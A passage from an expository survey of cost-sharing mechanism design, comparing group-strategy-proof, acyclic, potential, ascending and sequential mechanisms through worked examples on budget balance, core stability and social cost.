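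The earlier two-player example shows why. Serving one player costs 3, serving both costs 5, and the shares when both are served are 4 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Suppose player 1 values service at 3.5 and player 2 values it at 2. Player 1 would not pay 4 and player 2 would not pay 3, so a mechanism with these shares can only serve player 1 alone or nobody.

- If it serves player 1 alone, player 1 pays 3. But if player 1 reported a very high value, player 2 would also get the service, because player 2's price would be 1. Player 1 would then pay 4. A player with that high value could save 1 by reporting 3.5, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof.
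- If it serves nobody, player 2 can report 0. Player 1 then gets the service for 3 and gains 0.5, and player 2 loses nothing. The mechanism is not group-strategy-proof.

The conflict arises because the shares must add up to exactly the cost, which is submodular. If player 1 pays more than 3 when player 2 joins, player 2 must pay less than 2, which is less than player 2 would pay alone. Player 2 is then better off when both are served, while player 1 is worse off.

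The theorem needs one condition that the standing requirements leave open, which is that players can also refuse the service.

### One player pays and the others ride free

Immorlica and colleagues found group-strategy-proof mechanisms that collect the full cost where cross-monotonic shares cannot, and Penna and Ventre (2004) did so separately in *More Powerful and Simpler Cost-Sharing Methods*. In the simplest kind, one player pays for everybody.

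In the taxi example, serving one or two players costs 1 and serving three costs 2. Player 1 first chooses whether to pay 2 for all three to ride. If player 1 declines, player 1 does not ride, and player 2 chooses whether to pay 1 for players 2 and 3. If player 2 also declines, player 3 can ride alone for 1.

The payment always equals the cost, whereas cross-monotonic shares can guarantee only 3/4 of it. Coalitions cannot gain by misreporting, because free riders already have the best possible outcome and anyone else can do better only if an earlier player accepts a price above their own value.

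This depends on serving the free riders whether or not they want the service. If player 3 does not value the service and can refuse it, refusing lowers player 1's payment from 2 to 1 and player 3 loses nothing. Schoppmann therefore does not count these mechanisms as group-strategy-proof. If players cannot refuse, the same method also gets around Moulin's theorem for submodular costs. If serving one, two or three players costs 3, 5 or 6, player 1 could pay 6 for all three, twice the cost of serving player 1 alone.

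Penna and Ventre's method gives a fast, budget-balanced mechanism for Steiner trees. No cross-monotonic scheme can always balance the budget for this problem, even with unlimited computing time, because the core can be empty.

Making one player pay for everyone can waste a lot of welfare. If all three taxi passengers value the ride at 0.9, nobody travels, although two of them could share a taxi that costs 1 and is worth 1.8 to them together.

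### What to do with indifferent players

Immorlica and colleagues showed that cost shares must be cross-monotonic for any cost function if two conditions hold. The first is that there are no free riders, so everyone who gets the service pays something. The second is *upper continuity*, which means that a player who gets the service with every report above some amount also gets it when they report exactly that amount. The mechanism therefore always serves indifferent players. Schoppmann states the theorem with a right to refuse instead of the first condition.

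Suppose player i pays less when the mechanism serves a set S than when it also serves player j. Let the members of S report values high enough to guarantee them the service, and let everyone else except j refuse it. Player j's price is then j's share in S ∪ {j}. If j's value equals this price, upper continuity requires the mechanism to serve j. But j can refuse, which lowers i's payment and leaves j no worse off.

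A mechanism that sometimes excludes indifferent players can therefore use shares that are not cross-monotonic. Schoppmann ranks the players and considers every set whose members can all afford their shares. The mechanism keeps the sets that are best for the first player, then the ones among those that are best for the second player, and so on.

Under this rule, a player who takes the taxi alone pays 1, and two players pay 1/2 each. When all three ride, players 1 and 2 pay 1/2 each and player 3 pays 1. The shares always add up to the cost, but player 3's share rises from 1/2 to 1 when the group grows from two to three.

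Players 1 and 2 can each ride for 1/2 whenever someone else is willing to pay 1/2. They could do better only if someone with a value below 1/2 joined at a loss. Player 3 faces a price of 1 when the other two both value the ride at more than 1/2 or both value it at less than 1/2. To lower that price, one of them would have to give up a gain in the first case or accept a loss in the second. So no coalition can gain, even though players can refuse.

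Now suppose player 2's value is exactly 1/2 and the others' values are higher. The mechanism serves players 1 and 3 but not player 2. If it also served player 2, player 3 would want player 2 to drop out.

Schoppmann proved that when the cost depends only on the number of players served, an exactly budget-balanced and group-strategy-proof mechanism always exists for up to three players but may not exist for more. For scheduling equally long jobs, his mechanisms recover at least about 78% of the makespan, whereas cross-monotonic shares recover little more than half when there are many machines. Under his mechanisms, however, the social cost can exceed the minimum by a factor proportional to the number of players.

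### Fence monotonicity

Pountourakis and Vidali found the exact condition that a scheme must satisfy to have a group-strategy-proof mechanism, whatever the cost function. They call it *fence monotonicity*. Suppose the planner must serve every player in a set L and may add others from a larger set U. A player's *lowest share* is the least they pay in any set between L and U that includes them. For every choice of L and U, the scheme must meet three conditions:

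- Some set between L and U charges all its members their lowest shares.
- Every player in U outside L belongs to some set between L and U that charges all its members outside L their lowest shares.
- Suppose a set C within U leaves out part of L and charges one of its members less than that member's lowest share. Then some of the players left out of L can join C and pay only their own lowest shares.

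Cross-monotonic schemes meet all three conditions because, for every U, each player's share is lowest when all of U is served. The shares of 4 and 1 in the two-player example fail the condition about players outside L, because player 2 pays as little as 1 only when player 1 is also served, and player 1 then pays 4 instead of 3.

Fence monotonicity gets its name from the condition about C. In the taxi example, player 3 would pay less if player 2 stayed at home. But player 2 can always join the other two for 1/2, player 2's lowest share, and so stands in the way like a fence.

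Pountourakis and Vidali give an example with four players in which this fence is missing. Each player's share is 30, with three exceptions:

- If any two of players 1, 2 and 3 get the service by themselves, they pay 20 each.
- If exactly players 1, 2 and 3 get it, players 1 and 2 pay 20 and player 3 pays 30.
- If exactly players 3 and 4 get it, player 3 pays 20 and player 4 pays 30.

Suppose players 1 and 2 value the service at 25, player 4 values it at 30, and player 3's value is high enough to guarantee service. Player 4's net gain is zero in every outcome.

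If the mechanism serves players 1, 2 and 3, player 4 can report a very high value. Players 1 and 2 would then have to pay 30, so they drop out, and player 3's payment falls from 30 to 20. If the mechanism instead leaves out player 1, player 4 can refuse the service while players 1 and 2 report very high values. Players 1, 2 and 3 then get the service, so player 1 gains 5 and player 2 does not lose. The same lie works if the mechanism leaves out player 2. So whatever the mechanism does, some coalition can gain.

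To choose the served set, Pountourakis and Vidali look for a pair of sets L and U with three properties. Every member of L values the service at more than their lowest share, every other member of U values it at exactly their lowest share, and no group outside U could join with every member willing to pay. They proved that exactly one such pair exists for any reports. The group-strategy-proof mechanisms are those that serve a set between L and U in which everyone pays their lowest share. A Moulin mechanism serves all of U. Pountourakis and Vidali know of no fast way to find the pair in general.

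The characterisation has led to a better mechanism for edge cover, of which the taxi is a small case. *On Budget-Balanced Group-Strategyproof Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Immorlica and Pountourakis, 2012) constructs a group-strategy-proof mechanism that recovers the full cost, whereas cross-monotonic shares can guarantee only half. Its shares are not always in the core, because in some cases core shares can recover at most 3/4 of the cost.

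Immorlica and Pountourakis give a set cover example in which no group-strategy-proof mechanism can recover more than 18/19 of the cost. Pountourakis and Vidali found families of cost functions for which every group-strategy-proof mechanism has arbitrarily poor budget balance.

### Offering prices one player at a time

The planner can also settle for a weaker property than group-strategy-proofness. Guarding only against small coalitions does not help, because Schoppmann proved that if a mechanism has a cost-sharing scheme and no coalition of two can manipulate it, no coalition can. Weak group-strategy-proofness, which rules out only lies from which every member of the coalition gains, gives the planner much more freedom.

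*Beyond Moulin Mechanisms* (Mehta, Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2008) introduces *acyclic mechanisms*, which use this freedom. A Moulin mechanism offers all the remaining players their prices at once, whereas an acyclic mechanism offers them in a set order and, as soon as someone declines, removes that player and starts a new round.

In one of their examples, player x always pays 1/2, and player y pays 1/2 when served alone but 1 when served with x. Suppose y's value is 3/4 and x reports 1/4. If the mechanism asks y first, y declines the price of 1 and leaves. By reporting a value of 1, y could stay until x declined and then get the service for 1/2. If the mechanism asks x first, x declines and the round ends before y is offered a price. In the next round, y gets the service for 1/2 without lying.

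The order must keep players from seeing any fall in price in this way. A player's share must stay the same when players later in the order leave, and must not fall when players with the same position leave. The share can change in any way when an earlier player leaves, because the round then ends before the player hears their price. These conditions ensure that the prices a player hears never fall from one round to the next.

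This makes the mechanism weakly group-strategy-proof. Suppose every member of a coalition gains from a lie. Then they all get the service after lying, so they accept every price they are offered. If they also accepted every price when telling the truth, the outcome would be the same, so some member must drop out under the truth. Until the first one drops out, the rounds are the same with and without the lie. So when the coalition lies, that player is also offered the price they refused under the truth. Their final price is at least as high, so they lose by lying.

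Acyclic mechanisms are not always group-strategy-proof. If x values the service at 1/2 and y values it at 1, and both report truthfully, each gets the service and pays their full value, so neither gains. If x reports 0 instead, y pays 1/2 and gains 1/2. Mehta and colleagues observe that such a lie always leaves some member of the lying group worse off or without the service. Schoppmann points out that the lie would fail if players preferred paying their full value for the service to going without it.

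### Payments that rise over time

Many algorithms in which players' payments rise over time naturally provide such an order. Mehta and colleagues ask players for their shares in the order in which their payments stop rising.

Their vertex cover example can be read as three streets, A, B and C, that join four junctions in a line. Cameras at the junctions cost 8, 4, 6 and 8, in that order. Each street's payment rises at the same rate and counts towards the cameras at both its ends. At time 2, streets A and B have paid the 4 for the camera between them, and they stop. Street C continues until time 4, when its 4 and B's earlier 2 cover the 6 for the camera between B and C. The streets pay 2, 2 and 4, a total of 8 towards two cameras that cost 10.

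If street A drops out, B and C cover the cost of their shared camera by time 3 and pay 3 each. C's share is 4 when A is present, so the scheme is not cross-monotonic. But the mechanism makes offers to A and B before C, so if A refuses to pay 2, C is never offered a price of 4.

Mehta and colleagues show that this method recovers at least half of the cost for vertex cover. No group of streets pays more than its own cameras would cost, because the payments towards a camera never exceed its price. For Steiner trees the method also recovers half, which is the most that cross-monotonic shares can recover. For facility location, a related method recovers 1/1.61 of the cost, or about 62%, compared with at most 1/3 for cross-monotonic shares.

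Devanur, Mihail and Vazirani designed core-stable, strategy-proof mechanisms without cross-monotonic shares in *Strategyproof cost-sharing mechanisms for set cover and facility location games*. Mehta and colleagues later showed that these mechanisms are acyclic and therefore also weakly group-strategy-proof.

The method of Devanur and colleagues differs in one step. When a player stops paying, their payment no longer counts towards anything else. On the three streets, A and B again pay 2 each, but C must now pay the full 6 for the other camera. The payments total 10, which is exactly the cost, but B and C together pay 8 for a camera that would cost them 6. Dividing all payments by the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 fixes this. The three streets then pay about 1.1, 1.1 and 3.3, which recovers 55% of the cost.

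For set cover with n players in all, the divisor is H_n. In the earlier example with 100 teams of 100 players, the mechanism therefore recovers at least 10% of the cost, whereas cross-monotonic shares can guarantee at most 2%. For facility location, a divisor of 1.861 is always enough, which guarantees at least 53.7%.

A planner who does not need core stability can skip the division. Schoppmann's *egalitarian mechanisms* use a similar idea for any cost function. They repeatedly pick the group with the lowest added cost per member and charge each member that amount. They recover the full cost and are weakly group-strategy-proof. If serving two disjoint groups together never costs more than serving them separately, the mechanisms' social cost is at most about 2H_n times the minimum.

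For the taxi, this again gives shares of 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Unlike the ranking mechanism, it serves indifferent players. If player 2's value is exactly 1/2, player 2 can lower player 3's price from 1 to 1/2 by staying at home.

### Starting from an efficient set

Georgiou and Swamy give up protection against coalitions entirely. They turn any strategy-proof mechanism into one that covers its cost, as long as the original mechanism chooses sets with a low social cost and satisfies *no-bossiness*. This condition means that a player who changes their report but still gets the service does not change who else gets it.

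1. Run the original mechanism to choose a first set of players.
2. Offer each of them an equal share of the cost of serving the set, remove those who decline, and repeat until everyone accepts.
3. Charge each remaining player the highest price they have faced, including their price in the original mechanism.

The payments cover the cost because everyone pays at least an equal share of it. A player's payment also depends on the original price, because the player must have qualified for the first set. If that set has k members and costs C, the first player to leave has a value below C/k, the next below C/(k − 1), and so on, so the excluded values total at most H_k·C. If the original mechanism's social cost is at most α times the minimum, the new mechanism's is at most α(1 + H_n) times the minimum.

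The marginal contribution mechanism always chooses the efficient set, so α is 1. So for any cost function that never falls as players join, some strategy-proof mechanism covers the cost and keeps the social cost at most 1 + H_n times the minimum. Dobzinski and colleagues' result for excludable public goods shows that the logarithmic growth is unavoidable.

If three taxi passengers each value the ride at 0.6, the efficient set has two passengers, and we can break the tie in favour of passengers 1 and 2. Each would lose their place to passenger 3 by reporting less than 0.6, so their original price is 0.6. This is more than the equal share of 1/2, so each pays 0.6.

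Together they pay 1.2 for a taxi that costs 1, so they would do better to leave and hire their own. Player 3 can also help them at no cost by reporting 0, which lowers their prices to 0.5 each. Georgiou and Swamy guarantee only that no player pays more than the cost of serving that player alone, and only if serving two groups together never costs more than serving them separately. Their guarantee uses a refined version of the mechanism that lets a player pay their stand-alone cost when it is below the equal share.

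Finding the efficient set can be computationally hard, so Georgiou and Swamy also show how to build the original mechanism from an algorithm that finds low-cost solutions. The mechanism first solves a fractional version of the problem, in which the planner may leave a player partly unserved and count the same fraction of the player's value as a cost. It then serves only the players whom the fractional solution serves completely, using the algorithm to find a solution for them. If the algorithm's solutions always cost at most ρ times the fractional optimum, α is at most ρ + 1.

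For Steiner trees and forests, the social cost of the resulting mechanism is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum, whereas Moulin mechanisms that recover a fixed fraction of the cost can exceed the minimum by a squared logarithmic factor. The method also works for networks that must give each player several separate routes, and for scheduling on machines whose speeds vary by job.

### Comparing the alternatives

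All the mechanisms in the table are strategy-proof, and "weakly" stands for weak group-strategy-proofness.

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof | Resists coalitions | Core limits on payments hold | Fraction of the cost recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moulin mechanism with cross-monotonic shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 for submodular costs, 1/3 for facility location |
| One player pays for all (Immorlica and colleagues; Penna and Ventre) | Yes | Only if players cannot refuse the service | No | 1 |
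| Ranked players (Schoppmann) | Yes | Yes | Not always | About 0.78 for equally long jobs |
| Edge cover mechanism (Immorlica and Pountourakis) | Yes | Yes | Not always | 1 |
| Devanur and colleagues | Yes | Weakly | Yes | 1/1.861 for facility location, 1/H_n for set cover |
| Acyclic mechanisms from rising payments (Mehta and colleagues) | Yes | Weakly | Yes | 1/2 for vertex cover and Steiner trees, 1/1.61 for facility location |
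| Egalitarian mechanisms (Schoppmann) | Yes | Weakly | Not always | 1 |
| Georgiou and Swamy | Yes | No guarantee | Only for single players | At least 1 |

### An open characterisation

Mehta and colleagues asked which mechanisms are weakly group-strategy-proof, and Pountourakis and Vidali still listed the question as open when they settled it for group-strategy-proof mechanisms. Some weakly group-strategy-proof mechanisms are not acyclic. Mehta and colleagues describe one that offers player 1 a fixed price and player 2 a price that rises with player 1's report. Player 1 can lower player 2's price but never gains from doing so, so the mechanism is weakly group-strategy-proof. But player 2's payment depends on player 1's report as well as on who gets the service, so the mechanism has no cost-sharing scheme.

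According to Schoppmann, Mutuswami showed that a strategy-proof cost-sharing mechanism is weakly group-strategy-proof if no player can change another's outcome without changing their own. *Group-Strategy-Proofness In Private-Good Economies* later gave broader sufficient conditions that also cover auctions, matching and the division of tasks. No condition that is both necessary and sufficient appears to be known yet.

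## Several services at once

So far, each player has either received a single service or gone without it. *Combinatorial Cost Sharing*, by Shahar Dobzinski and Shahar Ovadia, considers several services at once, where a player's value for one can depend on which others they get. Neighbours who plan a pool may also want a gym, and a membership for both may be worth more than two separate memberships. Airlines need runways at several airports, and Dobzinski and Ovadia note that a long runway in New York is less attractive to an airline if all the runways in London are much shorter.

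Each player i has a private value v_i(B) for every *bundle* B of services. The mechanism gives player i a bundle A_i at a price p_i, so the net gain is v_i(A_i) − p_i. In the simplest case each service j has its own cost function c_j, and the total cost is

C(A) = Σ_j c_j(T_j),

where T_j is the set of players who get service j. More general cost functions allow for savings when the same builder provides the pool and the gym.

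A player's values for bundles of services are *additive* if each bundle is worth the sum of its parts, *submodular* if a service adds the same or less value when the player already has others, and *supermodular* if it adds the same or more. They are *symmetric* if a bundle's value depends only on the number of services in it.

The social cost is now the cost of everything provided plus the value that players miss by not getting every service. The core conditions still require that the payments cover the cost and that no group pays more than it would cost to provide the same bundles to that group alone.

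### Why one Moulin mechanism per service is not enough

The planner could run a separate Moulin mechanism for each service. Suppose the pool and the gym each cost 6 however many people use them, and the users of each split its cost equally. Two players have additive values:

| | Pool | Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Player 2 | 6.5 | 2.9 |

If both players tell the truth, player 1 declines to pay 3 for the pool, and player 2 pays the full 6 for it. The roles are reversed at the gym. Each player has a net gain of 0.5.

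Neither player gains by lying alone, because each mechanism is strategy-proof and, with additive values, the result at the pool does not change what the gym is worth. But if each player overstates their value for the service they care less about, both get both services. Each then pays 6 for a bundle worth 9.4 and gains 3.4.

With only a pool, player 1 would lose 0.1 by overstating its value, so player 2 would have to pay player 1 to do it. With two services, the players can offset such losses by lying about the gym as well. Both strictly gain, so the combined mechanism is not even weakly group-strategy-proof, although each part is group-strategy-proof.

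Individual strategy-proofness also fails when the services are substitutes. Suppose player 1 wants only one of the two services and values the pool at 5 and the gym at 4. Players 2 and 3 want only the gym and each value it at 10. All three start by sharing both services at a price of 2 per service. In each round, the players keep the services they want at the current prices, and nobody can rejoin a service after leaving it.

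Player 1 would gain 3 from the pool and 2 from the gym, so player 1 keeps the pool and leaves the gym. Players 2 and 3 leave the pool, which raises its price to 6. Player 1 then declines the pool and gets neither service. If player 1 had claimed to want only the gym, all three would have shared it at 2 each, and player 1 would have gained 2.

Cross-monotonicity still holds for each service, since prices only rise as players leave. But player 1 gave up the gym because of a pool price that later rose. With a single service, a player gives up nothing by staying in.

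Letting players rejoin does not solve the problem. Suppose there are two players who each want only one service. Player 1 values the pool at 5 and the gym at 4, and player 2 values the pool at 4 and the gym at 5. Neither would pay the full cost of 6 alone, so they have to share one service at 3 each. The player who gets their favourite gains 2 and the other gains 1. If the rule would pick the gym, player 1 can claim to have no use for it, which leaves the pool as the only service they can share.

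### Cases that reduce to a single choice

The Moulin mechanism still works if each player wants one fixed bundle and has no use for part of it. Birmpas, Courcoubetis and colleagues, in *Cost-sharing Models in Participatory Sensing*, study this case for applications that buy sensor readings, such as speed and acceleration, and share the cost of each sensor. If P_i is player i's bundle, c_j is the fixed cost of service j, and y_j is the number of players in the served set R who want service j, player i pays

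ξ(i, R) = Σ_{j∈P_i} c_j / y_j.

A newcomer can only increase the numbers y_j, so these shares are cross-monotonic. A single Moulin mechanism that offers everyone their whole bundle is therefore group-strategy-proof.

This guarantee covers lies about values but not about which bundle a player wants. Suppose the pool costs 6 and the gym costs 2. Player 1 wants only the pool and values it at 7. Player 2 wants both or nothing and values the pair at 4.5. Player 2 declines the price of 3 + 2 = 5, so player 1 pays 6. If player 1 claims to want both services, the price is 4 for each player, player 2 accepts, and player 1 saves 2.

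The planner could also sell all the services as one package. In the example with additive values, the package costs 12, both players accept a price of 6, and each gains 3.4 without lying. But in the example with three players, everyone would pay 4 for a pool and a gym, although the gym alone would be nearly as good at half the cost. Georgiou and Swamy use reductions of this kind. Dobzinski and Ovadia point out that the resulting social cost can exceed the minimum by a factor proportional to the number of services.

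### Adding a potential to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

The marginal contribution mechanism works for any number of services. It belongs to a family named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, or *VCG* for short. Its weakness is that it may not cover the cost. Dobzinski and Ovadia remedy this by replacing the cost in its formulas with a larger function P. Their *potential mechanism* chooses the bundles A that maximise

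Σ_i v_i(A_i) − P(A)

according to the reports, and charges player i

p_i = W_{−i} − [Σ_{j≠i} v_j(A_j) − P(A)],

where W_{−i} is the largest value that the first expression can reach if player i gets nothing. Telling the truth is best for the same reason as in the marginal contribution mechanism, whatever function P the planner fixes in advance.

To cover the cost, the planner has to choose P carefully. One way to leave out player i is to take away i's bundle and change nothing else, so W_{−i} is at least the surplus (with P as the cost) that this would produce. It follows that

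p_i ≥ P(A) − P(A without A_i).

If these differences add up to at least C(A), the payments cover the cost. The *potential function* of Hart and Mas-Colell is the only function, starting from zero when nobody gets anything, for which they add up to exactly C(A) for every A. Each difference is then the player's Shapley value when the players' bundles are fixed. The formula is

P(A) = Σ_{I ⊆ N, I ≠ ∅} [(|I| − 1)! (n − |I|)! / n!] · C(A_I),

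where A_I gives the members of I their bundles and everyone else nothing. The same sum appeared in the worst-case welfare loss of the Shapley mechanism, and came to 21 for the multicast tree. For a service that costs 6 however many people use it, the potential is 6 for one user, 6 + 3 = 9 for two and 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 for three.

This removes player 1's reason to lie in the example with three players:

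| Outcome | Total value | Potential | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three get the gym | 24 | 11 | 13 |
| Player 1 gets the pool, the others the gym | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Only players 2 and 3 get the gym | 20 | 9 | 11 |

The mechanism gives everyone the gym. Player 1 pays 11 − (20 − 11) = 2, and so do the others, which covers the cost exactly. Player 1 gains 2 by telling the truth.

Coalitions can still manipulate the potential mechanism. In the example with additive values, it gives the same result as separate Moulin mechanisms, and the players can gain 3.4 each with the same joint lie. The mechanism can also violate the core limits, even for a single service. If two players value a pool at 5 each, their total value of 10 exceeds the potential of 9, so both get the pool. Each pays 0 − (5 − 9) = 4. Together they pay 8 for a pool they could build themselves for 6.

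In return, the mechanism limits the social cost for all kinds of values. With submodular costs, the social cost is at most H_n times the minimum, where H_n is again the harmonic number. The proof takes three steps:

1. The potential of the chosen outcome A is at least its cost. The social cost of A is therefore at most P(A) plus the value that players miss.
2. Since A maximises value minus potential, that sum is no larger than the same sum for the efficient outcome.
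3. The potential of the efficient outcome is at most H_n times its cost.

The first step is weaker if costs are only *subadditive*, meaning that providing two sets of bundles together never costs more than providing them separately, and the bound becomes 2H_n. Without subadditivity, the mechanism can do much worse. Suppose serving up to nine of ten players is free, serving all ten costs 1, and each player's value is 0.11. The potential of serving all ten is only 0.1, so the mechanism serves everybody at a social cost of 1. Leaving one player out would reduce the social cost to 0.11.

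How much the players overpay depends on their values. For submodular costs, Dobzinski and Ovadia prove that the payments never exceed H_n times the cost in three cases:

- The values are supermodular.
- The values are symmetric, and the cost depends only on how many services each player gets.
- There are only two players.

Outside these cases the players can pay far more than the services cost. Suppose there are n services, each named after one of the n players, and nobody can use the service that bears their own name. Providing one service costs 1 and providing two or more costs 2, regardless of the number of users. Every player places a high value on getting one service and doesn't mind which. No single service can be used by everyone, so serving all the players costs 2. If any one player went without, the others could all use the service named after that player, at a cost of 1. Each player's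 participation therefore raises the cost by 1, and the mechanism charges each player that amount, so ten players pay 10 for services that cost 2.

If the players can have additive values, every VCG mechanism of this form that always covers its cost must use a function at least as large as the potential P. Dobzinski and Ovadia leave open how much the potential mechanism overcharges when costs are subadditive but not submodular, even for one service.

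### Finalising one player at a time

The Moulin mechanism offers rising prices instead of calculating payments from the reports of everyone at once. In 2022, Birmpas, Markakis and Schäfer, in *Cost Sharing over Combinatorial Domains*, adapted this process to several services with separate costs. Their mechanism works as follows:

1. Start with every player sharing every service.
2. Set the price of each service to the highest average cost per user, c_j(R)/|R|, among all the sets R that have shared it so far. Every user faces the same price.
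3. Find the bundle that each remaining player would choose at these prices. If several are equally good, take the largest.
4. Give the player with the smallest bundle that bundle for good, and remove this player from all other services.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every player has a final bundle.

Suppose the pool costs 6 and the gym costs 9. Three players have symmetric values. Either service alone is worth 5, 6 and 8 to players 1, 2 and 3, and the second adds 1, 5 and 7.

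| Round | Pool price | Gym price | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Final bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Pool | Both | Both | Player 1: pool |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | – | Both | Both | Player 2: both |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | – | – | Both | Player 3: both |

Player 1 pays 2 and the others pay 6.5 each, which adds up to the total cost of 15.

The price in step 2 is the highest average so far because the current average can fall when a player leaves. Birmpas and colleagues call the resulting shares *trace-monotonic*. A service's *trace* is the order in which players leave it, and the price must not fall along the trace. Cross-monotonicity is stricter because it compares every pair of sets, including pairs that never occur in the same run. A planner can therefore find trace-monotonic prices for any cost function, but those prices may collect too much. With the taxis that cost 1 and hold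 two people, three players face a price of 2/3 each. If one declines, the price stays at 2/3, although the other two could share a taxi for 1/2 each.

### Why the values must be symmetric

Trace-monotonic prices do not protect a player whose final bundle later becomes more expensive. In the earlier example with three players, player 1 chose the pool at a price of 2. If the mechanism made this choice final, players 2 and 3 would leave the pool, and player 1's payment of 2 would not cover the pool's cost of 6. If the mechanism instead raised player 1's price, player 1 would again have a reason to lie.

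Symmetric, submodular values rule this out, because all players then want the cheapest services and differ only in how many they want. The smallest bundle lies inside every other player's bundle, and everyone who remains will keep the services in it, so the prices of those services never change again. The final bundles are nested from smallest to largest.

Nesting also explains why the mechanism is weakly group-strategy-proof. Suppose a coalition lies, and that its run first differs from the truthful run in some round. Prices are the same up to that round and can only rise afterwards. In the truthful run, one player, i, gets a final bundle in that round.

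- If i belongs to the coalition, i already gets the best bundle at these prices and can only face the same prices or higher ones after the lie.
- If i does not belong to it, some member k has taken i's place by asking for a bundle no larger than i's. Under the truth, k gets all those services at the same prices, plus any others that are worth their price to k.

Either way, some member of the coalition does not gain.

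The symmetry condition excludes anyone who cares which services they get. It suits close substitutes, such as several batches of similar data, better than it suits different services, such as a pool and a gym. Acyclic mechanisms also handle several units, but the units must be identical. Birmpas and colleagues expect that going beyond symmetric submodular values will need entirely new ideas.

Their guarantees depend on a number α ≥ 1 that measures how much the average cost can rise as a group grows:

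α · c(S)/|S| ≥ c(T)/|T| whenever T contains S.

For the taxis, α is 4/3, because the average cost is 1/2 for two players and 2/3 for three. The mechanism collects between 1 and α times the cost, and its social cost is at most 2α³H_n times the minimum. If each service's cost is submodular and depends only on the number of users, α is 1. The payments then equal the cost, and the social cost is at most H_n times the minimum, which matches the limit for a single public good up to a constant factor.

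Birmpas and colleagues don't state a core property, but their definitions limit what groups pay. The price of a service is the average cost of serving some set that includes all its final users, and this price is at most α times the average cost of serving any group of those users. So no group pays more than α times the cost of providing its members' bundles to them alone. When α is 1, the payments are in the core.

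The core conditions protect players less here than they did with one service. A group made up only of served players could never gain by leaving then, but now its members may want services they did not get. Suppose the pool and the gym cost 6 each. Players 1 and 2 both value a first service at 5, and a second one adds 4 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2. At a price of 3 per service, player 2 takes only the pool. The gym's price then rises to 6 for player 1, who gives it up. But the gym is worth 6.5 to them together, so both would gain by leaving, building both services, and splitting the gym's cost 3.8 to 2.2. The payments are still in the core, because the core conditions only cover the bundles that players received.

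### Letting players choose in turn

Moulin's *sequential mechanism* allows all kinds of values. The planner puts the players in a fixed order. Each one chooses a bundle and pays what it adds to the cost of the bundles already chosen:

p_i = C(A_1, …, A_i) − C(A_1, …, A_{i−1}).

These payments add up to exactly the total cost. The mechanism is weakly group-strategy-proof because the coalition member who comes earliest in the order faces the same prices whatever the coalition does, and so cannot gain.

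In the example with additive values, player 1 pays 6 for the gym, and player 2 then gets the gym for free and pays 6 for the pool. Player 1 gains 0.5 and player 2 gains 3.4. Player 1 could help player 2 further by buying the pool too, but would lose 3.1 by doing so, and no one later in the order could return the favour.

A group may still be able to manipulate the mechanism if one of its members is equally happy with two bundles. When costs are submodular, that player can lower prices for players further down the order by taking the larger bundle. The mechanism is fully group-strategy-proof if it always assigns the largest of a player's best bundles and that bundle also helps the others most. Dobzinski and Ovadia show that this works for submodular costs if the values are supermodular, or if the values are symmetric and costs depend only on how many services each player gets.

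The weakness of the sequential mechanism is that its social cost can be up to n times the minimum when costs are subadditive. As with incremental shares for a single service, the worst case is a public good that every player values at just under its full cost.

Birmpas and colleagues show that the loss is smaller when sharing saves less. With subadditive costs, each player could have taken their bundle from the efficient outcome for at most its stand-alone cost. The social cost is therefore at most the sum of those stand-alone costs, plus the value that players miss in the efficient outcome. In the security camera example, any street alone costs 1. If at most k streets meet at a junction, a camera covers at most k streets, so a group of streets costs at least 1/k per street. The stand-alone costs then total at most k times the group's cost, and the social cost is at most k times the minimum.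 In a city grid where four streets meet at each junction, the social cost is at most 4 times the minimum for any number of streets.

More generally, if the average cost of every group is at least 1/α times the smallest stand-alone cost among its members, the social cost is at most αH_n times the minimum. This bound is useful when costs are nearly proportional to the number of users, while the ascending mechanism is better when a large group lowers the average cost.

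Birmpas and colleagues found only one kind of cost for which neither bound is good, and they call it artificial. Serving player j alone costs √j, and serving a group costs as much as serving its most expensive member. The costs of a shared runway also work this way. Such costs are submodular, so the potential mechanism still keeps the social cost within H_n times the minimum.

For submodular costs, the sequential mechanism's payments are in the core because each player pays the incremental cost of their chosen bundle. For other subadditive costs, the payments can be outside the core. For example, if three players in turn take taxis that seat two and cost 1 each, they pay 1, 0 and 1, but the first and third could share one taxi for 1.

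The table compares the three mechanisms when costs are submodular. For the ascending mechanism, each service's cost must also depend only on the number of its users.

| Mechanism | Values allowed | Resists coalitions | Payments divided by cost | Social cost compared with the minimum | Core limits on payments hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential (Dobzinski and Ovadia) | Any | No | Up to H_n in three cases, otherwise can reach n/2 | At most H_n times | No |
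| Ascending (Birmpas and colleagues) | Symmetric and submodular | Weakly | 1 | At most H_n times | Yes |
| Sequential (Moulin) | Any | Weakly | 1 | At most n times | Yes |

### Repeated choices without money

The telescope mechanism of Onyeze and colleagues, in which research groups pay with credits, also extends to several services. In each period, players have new additive values for each service, and the planner faces a new submodular cost function. The planner can run the potential mechanism in every period and collect the payments in credits. Since the payments cover each period's cost, the total cost never exceeds the number of credits the planner issued.

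Credits are worthless after the last period, so telling the truth is no longer best. For example, a lone player who bids truthfully and whose values never exceed 1/2 would never get a good that costs 1 credit, and would end up with unused credits. In the equilibrium that Onyeze and colleagues study, each player bids their values multiplied by a constant, chosen so that their credits last almost exactly to the end. Because the underlying mechanism is strategy-proof, any gain in a player's average value per period from bidding differently shrinks to zero as the number of periods grows. The planner does not need to know how likely different values are.

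The core guarantee is the same as for one service, with a factor of about H_n. The potential mechanism's overcharging does not weaken this guarantee, because the lost surplus that determines the factor already includes any payments above cost.

An example with two players and a single good that costs 1 credit shows that the factor cannot be smaller. Each player has enough credits to cover the good's full cost in a quarter of the periods. In half of the periods, one randomly chosen player values the good at just under 1 and the other at just under 1/2. In a quarter of the periods, only player 1 values it, at 1, and in the remaining quarter only player 2 does.

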